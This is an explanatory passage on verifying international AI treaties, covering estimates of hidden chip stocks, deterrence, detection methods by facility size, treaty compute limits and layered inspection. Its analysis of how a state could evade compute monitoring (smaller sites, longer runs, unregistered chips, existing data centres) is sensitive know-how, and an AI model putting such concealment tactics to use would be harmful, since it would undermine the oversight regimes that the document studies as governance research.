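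The model estimates how many chips China could divert from a future world stock. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the total sold by the end of 2025. China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the agreement, and the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. According to a passage quoted in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (an 80 per cent interval), or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

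The commenter who quoted the passage gives the median as 1.5 million H100e. A co-author replied that this is the amount before allowing for detection, so it is not an estimate of the size of a project that survives. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100e, and one version places it beneath a hydroelectric dam. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, 500,000 H100e would need about 220 MW of IT power and 1.5 million would need about 660 MW, either of which a large dam could supply.

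In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using sales records to find those outside the giant data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, similarly say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

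Alexander then applies the 98.5 per cent to China's chips alone, which is a stronger claim because the quoted passage measures the hidden stock against the whole world's computing. ChinaTalk's broad estimate, which includes computing rented abroad, put China's share of the world total at about 14 per cent at the end of 2025. If the share were the same in 2029, the median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would be about 5 per cent of China's computing, and the United States could account for the other 95 per cent or so.

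The hidden stock is large by present standards, at more than twice the median estimate of 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The scenario still predicts slow progress for a covert project, because the open projects would have so much more computing. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make rapid AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario goes to AI research, so the covert project has a two-hundredth of the research computing. If each tenfold cut had the same effect, the covert project's progress would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. This extrapolates well beyond a tenfold cut and assumes that the covert project gets no help from better published methods.

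According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a hidden 1.5 per cent of computing would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Rivals would have that long to find the project, but the calculation doesn't estimate when they would. The group is more tentative about detection. It thinks a rival would very likely detect a project of that size with existing methods, but it is less sure of this than of detection in the scenario's 2040, when governments have reliable lie detectors and ways to monitor AI systems without exposing private data. Neither tool is ready for that use today.

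### Objections to the model

The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis a lot.

The main technical objection is that far more efficient algorithms could let a secret project train AI on modest hardware. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that researchers will probably find such algorithms, and that controlling giant data centres would then achieve little. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another critic asks whether the model allows for a covert project that builds a brain-like system and scales it up. The reply there is that sudden improvements needing far less computing than the frontier uses have been rare. Another participant guesses that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing.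 If so, open projects would have an advantage, but a single exception could be enough to undermine the model.

The plan would let computing grow while holding algorithms back, so that most progress comes from chips, which are harder than ideas to get to a covert project. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments and companies could quickly use an enormous stock of permitted chips for research it had forbidden. Limiting the number of chips instead would reduce that danger, but it would make each hidden chip more important. A secret stock of 100,000 GPUs would matter little if the world had 200 million H100e, but it would matter a great deal if the world had dismantled most of its AI computing.

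A participant in the same discussion points out that the American and Chinese governments could themselves cheat, running covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider. If officials from both countries sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results from the public, both governments would learn about any efficient new algorithm and could use it secretly. Making the research public would remove that advantage, but it would also give the algorithm to everybody.

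Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls some of the measures against cheating "pretty far-out" and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set their interests aside. These political doubts also affect the 0.1 to 1.4 per cent range, which depends on the United States carrying out the plan competently. If enforcement were slower or patchier, China could presumably hide more.

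### Deterrence and reliable observation

Some strategists hope to deter dangerous state projects with threats, with or without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state came close to building AI that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would hold back for fear of this. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

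The threat works only if rivals can see what they are threatening. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they can, because frontier data centres are enormous and AI companies are poorly protected against spies. Harris and Harris (2025) provide independent support for the second point in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examines what it would take to secure an American state project, from its staff and chip suppliers to the stray signals its equipment gives off. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports their warning that weaknesses in existing data centres could doom such a project from the start. Harris and Harris also learned of an attack on one component that would have shut a data centre for months had it succeeded.

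Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, disputes the assumption that rivals can reliably observe each other's AI progress. Chips and buildings are only indirect evidence of what a state's AI can do, and an advance in algorithms may leave no outward sign. A rival could miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believes one has happened.

The danger of a false alarm depends heavily on how rare covert projects are. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has one, and that an intelligence service would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of real cases and in 10 per cent of cases where there is nothing to find. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

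(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 per cent

A government that attacked on that evidence would usually be acting on a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, the figure would rise to 81 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but real intelligence services made serious errors about Iraq. They missed most of its nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2003 the United States invaded partly over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

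Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the stronger case about the existence of a very large project, and Arnold about its progress. Deterrence requires knowing both, because rivals have to decide when and where to act. A sponsor that wanted to avoid an attack might reveal some of its work, as states sometimes let rivals photograph their missiles, but rivals would have little reason to believe it had revealed everything.

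The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing if the agreement failed. A hidden stock of chips would also weaken this threat, because an attacker can only destroy chips it has located. In the scenario, 500,000 hidden H100e are a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's stock. If both sides destroyed each other's declared sites, those chips could become the largest working AI cluster left.

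## The scale at which concealment becomes implausible

A hidden stock of 500,000 H100 equivalents would need hundreds of megawatts, so several kinds of observer could notice it. A few dozen chips in an office basement would probably go unnoticed. Concealment becomes implausible somewhere between those sizes, depending on how many detection methods observers can combine and how long the project has to stay secret.

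### Detection by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten rate detection methods at four facility sizes, with and without an effort by the operator to hide. The table gives their overall judgement and the largest run each site could complete in 100 days under the worked example's assumptions.

| H100s at one site | IT power | Run in 100 days (FLOP) | If nobody hides the site | If the operator hides it |
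|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Observers cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The judgement about ordinary sites depends on a single open study, Clymer's classifier, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published, so smaller sites may be detectable too. The judgement about hidden sites is weaker because researchers have barely studied active concealment.

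Satellites are also the only physical method in the comparison that requires no one's consent. A state that sponsors a project can close its airspace and withhold its utilities' records, so observers have the fewest ways to detect state projects, even though states are the sponsors most able to build a large hidden site.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect intercepted communications to reveal little, because during training the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the site, and traffic across its boundary is modest and intermittent. Geophysical sensors have to be placed close to the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for finding unknown sites.

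Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide. This fits the findings of Teague and colleagues on a seabed cluster of that size, although that study did not assess underground or disguised sites in the same detail.

Counting chips does not yet give a tighter upper limit. Even if governments tracked down 98.5 per cent of existing chips (the share Astral Codex Ten reports), about 500,000 of the roughly 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would still be missing.

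### Run sizes and treaty limits

Whether a site of a given size matters depends on what a law or treaty forbids. The next table applies the formula from the worked example to training runs of four sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | IT power | H100s for one year | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 79 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 790 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 38 MW | 7,900 | 10 MW |
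| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 376 MW | 79,000 | 103 MW |

A single site drawing just under 10 MW could therefore reach about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is the threshold in the three American state laws and ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. Governments cannot reliably enforce either threshold by satellite. This limitation matters less for those laws, which rely on companies to report themselves, than it would for a treaty between rivals.

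Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set numerical limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Some limit the speed of a computing cluster as well as the total size of a training run. The table converts the speed limits into numbers of H100s, using the worked example's peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. With 8-bit numbers, half as many chips would reach the same speed.

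| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors runs above (FLOP) | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

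A limit on computing speed gives observers more time. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach their limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit of 100,000 would reach the same total in about nine and a half months. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so a state might exceed either speed limit in secret.

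The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would draw about 20 kW, too little for a satellite or utility to pick them out. They could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but would take about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore relies on other ways of finding chips, including sales records, compulsory declarations, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. The draft considers this approach technically sufficient today, but expects advances in AI to weaken it.

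A low limit is easier to break in secret, but it also leaves a larger margin for error, because a hidden run that barely exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP would use a five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. With a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors would mostly have to look for very large sites, but a developer could lawfully train a model with twice Grok 4's compute. Governments that fear what models at today's level could do would need a lower limit, and would therefore have to search for smaller sites too.

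Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of a treaty do. Lowering the limit makes hidden sites smaller and harder to tell from other buildings, but it interferes much less with monitoring known chips or tracking new ones. They add that if governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that.

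### Six layers of verification

Since no method works at every size, treaty designers propose using several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", three of them technical and three dependent on people. Each layer should be able to detect both hidden use of a declared site and an undeclared site.

| Layer | Against hidden use | Against an undeclared site | Main weakness |
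|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Chips refuse to run without approval | Older chips lack the features, and hackers may defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Sealed servers refuse to run without approval | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power readings reveal more work than the operator declared | Inspectors check where sampled chips have gone | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
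| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the run | Builders, suppliers or staff report the site | A small, loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Accounts of the work conflict | Accounts of purchases or buildings conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or hackers find evidence of the run | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the site | The sponsor has its own counterintelligence |

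Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement rather than one of the six, because a determined state can build where satellites will not recognise a data centre. Their verdict is harsher than Koopmanschap and Barten's, mainly because Baker and colleagues assume throughout that a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. They still consider the images useful, because a state that builds underground or underwater to avoid them has to hire specialist contractors, whose employees might reveal the project.

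If the layers fail independently, their chances of detection combine quickly:

chance that at least one layer detects a violation = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six layers has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a covert project. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 88 per cent. The same calculation gives the chance of finding at least one of many sites.

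The layers can also protect one another. To weaken a chip's security features, a state would need people to alter the design or tamper with finished chips. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Any of them could become a whistleblower.

Adding layers helps only if they cover every route to a violation. Suppose that inspectors would detect hidden use 95 per cent of the time but an undeclared site only 50 per cent of the time. A rational sponsor would build the undeclared site, so the whole system would detect violations no more than 50 per cent of the time. A sponsor could also spread a violation over both routes and stay below the limit on each. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each route at half the overall limit.

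### Failures that several methods share

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but a single cause could defeat several at once. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all need people who know about the project, so all three would weaken if AI systems took over most of the research.

The three technical layers all depend on known AI chips, so a sponsor with old, unregistered chips could avoid them. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would undermine these layers if it ever became highly effective. They think the methods that depend on people could still work, because such a network would probably involve many accomplices.

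The earlier example can show how much this matters. Suppose each layer's average chance of detection is still 30 per cent, but the three technical layers share a weakness, so that half the time they all fail and the other half each has a 60 per cent chance. Suppose the same is true of the three layers that depend on people.

| How the layers fail | Chance that at least one detects the project |
|---|---|
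| All six independently | 88% |
| In two groups of three, with unrelated causes | 72% |
| All six together | 50% |

In the worst case, six layers do little better than one good one. A state with a small, heavily automated team and a stock of unregistered chips would come closest to this case. An inspectorate deciding what to fund should therefore ask whether a new method would still work if its existing ones failed. For example, a second sensor on declared chips adds little against a sponsor that uses only undeclared ones.

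### Weighing two signals

An observer usually has to judge partial evidence about a particular place. The usual method is to start with odds and adjust them for each signal:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal at a covert site / chance of the signal at an innocent site)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An intelligence service thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an industrial site hides AI training, which is odds of 1 to 49. A thermal image then shows steady heat day and night. If 90 per cent of covert sites and 10 per cent of innocent ones would look like this, a covert site is nine times as likely as an innocent one to produce this image. The odds therefore rise to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent.

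Next, the service obtains power records that show a high, flat load. Suppose that 90 per cent of covert sites and 10 per cent of innocent ones have such a load. The machines that produce the heat also consume the power, so an innocent site that gives off steady heat, such as a bitcoin mine or a cold store, is much more likely than most to have a flat load. If 45 per cent of such sites do, the odds only double, and the probability rises from 16 to 27 per cent. If the load and the heat were unrelated, the odds would rise ninefold again, and the probability would reach 62 per cent.

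A signal with a different cause would add more evidence. For example, a supplier might report that the site's owner has bought thousands of fast network switches, which a cold store or a bitcoin mine would hardly need. If this report is also nine times as likely at a covert site as elsewhere, the probability that the site is covert rises to 77 per cent.

The absence of a signal is weaker evidence that a site is innocent when covert sponsors are careful. If concealment works well enough that only 30 per cent of covert sites show steady heat, an image without it lowers the probability that a site is covert only from the original 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A government that found nothing in a year of satellite images might therefore learn little about the projects it feared most.

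Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence in escalating steps. Inspectors might first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in its computing. A probability of 27 per cent might justify the early steps, which place little burden on an innocent operator.

### Short runs and long projects

Observers have more chances to discover a project that lasts longer. If the chance of discovery in each year is q, and the years are independent, then over t years:

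chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − q)^t

| Chance per year | Within 100 days | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | 88% |

Nobody knows the true value of q, which would also change during a project. Even so, the table helps to explain why an observer that is likely to expose a three-year programme may still miss a 100-day run. It also shows the advantage of using an existing data centre. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20 per cent, a sponsor that spends two years building a site before a 100-day run faces a 40 per cent total chance of discovery, compared with 6 per cent for a sponsor that hides the same run in a data centre that is already open.

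A sponsor can also choose a smaller site and a longer run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 H100s and 38 MW for 100 days, or about 2,600 H100s and 3.4 MW for three years. The smaller site is below the size that satellites reliably detect, but observers have 11 times as long to find it. If the yearly chance of discovery is 50 per cent at the larger site, the longer run is less likely to be discovered only if the yearly chance at the smaller site is below about 6 per cent. The chance of discovery by satellite might fall that far, but the chance of a leak probably would not, since the research staff might be the same size in both cases.

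An inspectorate that arrives a month after the run ends may seize the chips and still not get every copy of the model.

### Larger frontier runs, smaller sites for the same capability

All these figures change from year to year. The record for power at a single site grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, but the site needed to match an existing model shrinks as chips become more efficient and better algorithms require less computing.

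The rate of improvement in algorithms is hard to measure, so the next table assumes, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with the yearly gain of roughly 40 per cent in computing per megawatt, this would reduce the power needed by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Both columns start from the worked example's 190 MW.

| Years later | Site at the new frontier | Site that could match the original model |
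|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 MW | 190 MW |
| 1 | 440 MW | 45 MW |
| 2 | 1,000 MW | 11 MW |
| 3 | 2,300 MW | 2.6 MW |

Each year, it would therefore become harder to hide a frontier run but easier to hide a run that matched an older model. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a site able to reproduce the original model in 100 days would, after about two years, be near the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Reaching 10 MW would take almost three years if algorithms improved only twofold a year, and nearly nine if only chip efficiency improved. At the threefold rate, a sponsor willing to train for a year could use a 10 MW site after about 14 months.

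A covert project might not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the project would have to steal them or discover its own. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues which found that several of the most important innovations affect small and large training runs differently. A team with a small site might gain less from those methods, or be unable to test them properly. It could still run the small experiments that produce many innovations. Scher puts the upper limit for such experiments at around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days at the worked example's speed.

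A treaty with a fixed FLOP limit would slowly lose its effect, because each year a lawful run could produce a more capable model. At the illustrative rate of progress, governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its level each year to hold capability constant. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 4 MW for 100 days to reach, would fall to about 4 × 10²³ in three years. With chips no better than H100s, a 100-day run at the lower limit would take about 110 chips and 0.15 MW.

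For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities. If governments needed longer, they could limit chip production, and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research on algorithms itself.

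A successful ban would also stop the growth of lawful frontier runs, so a covert project would no longer have to keep up with them. It would only have to match and then pass the last models trained before the ban, and the site needed for that would keep shrinking as long as chips and algorithms improved. A covert project would therefore be easiest to find at the start of the ban, when matching the frontier would still require a large site.
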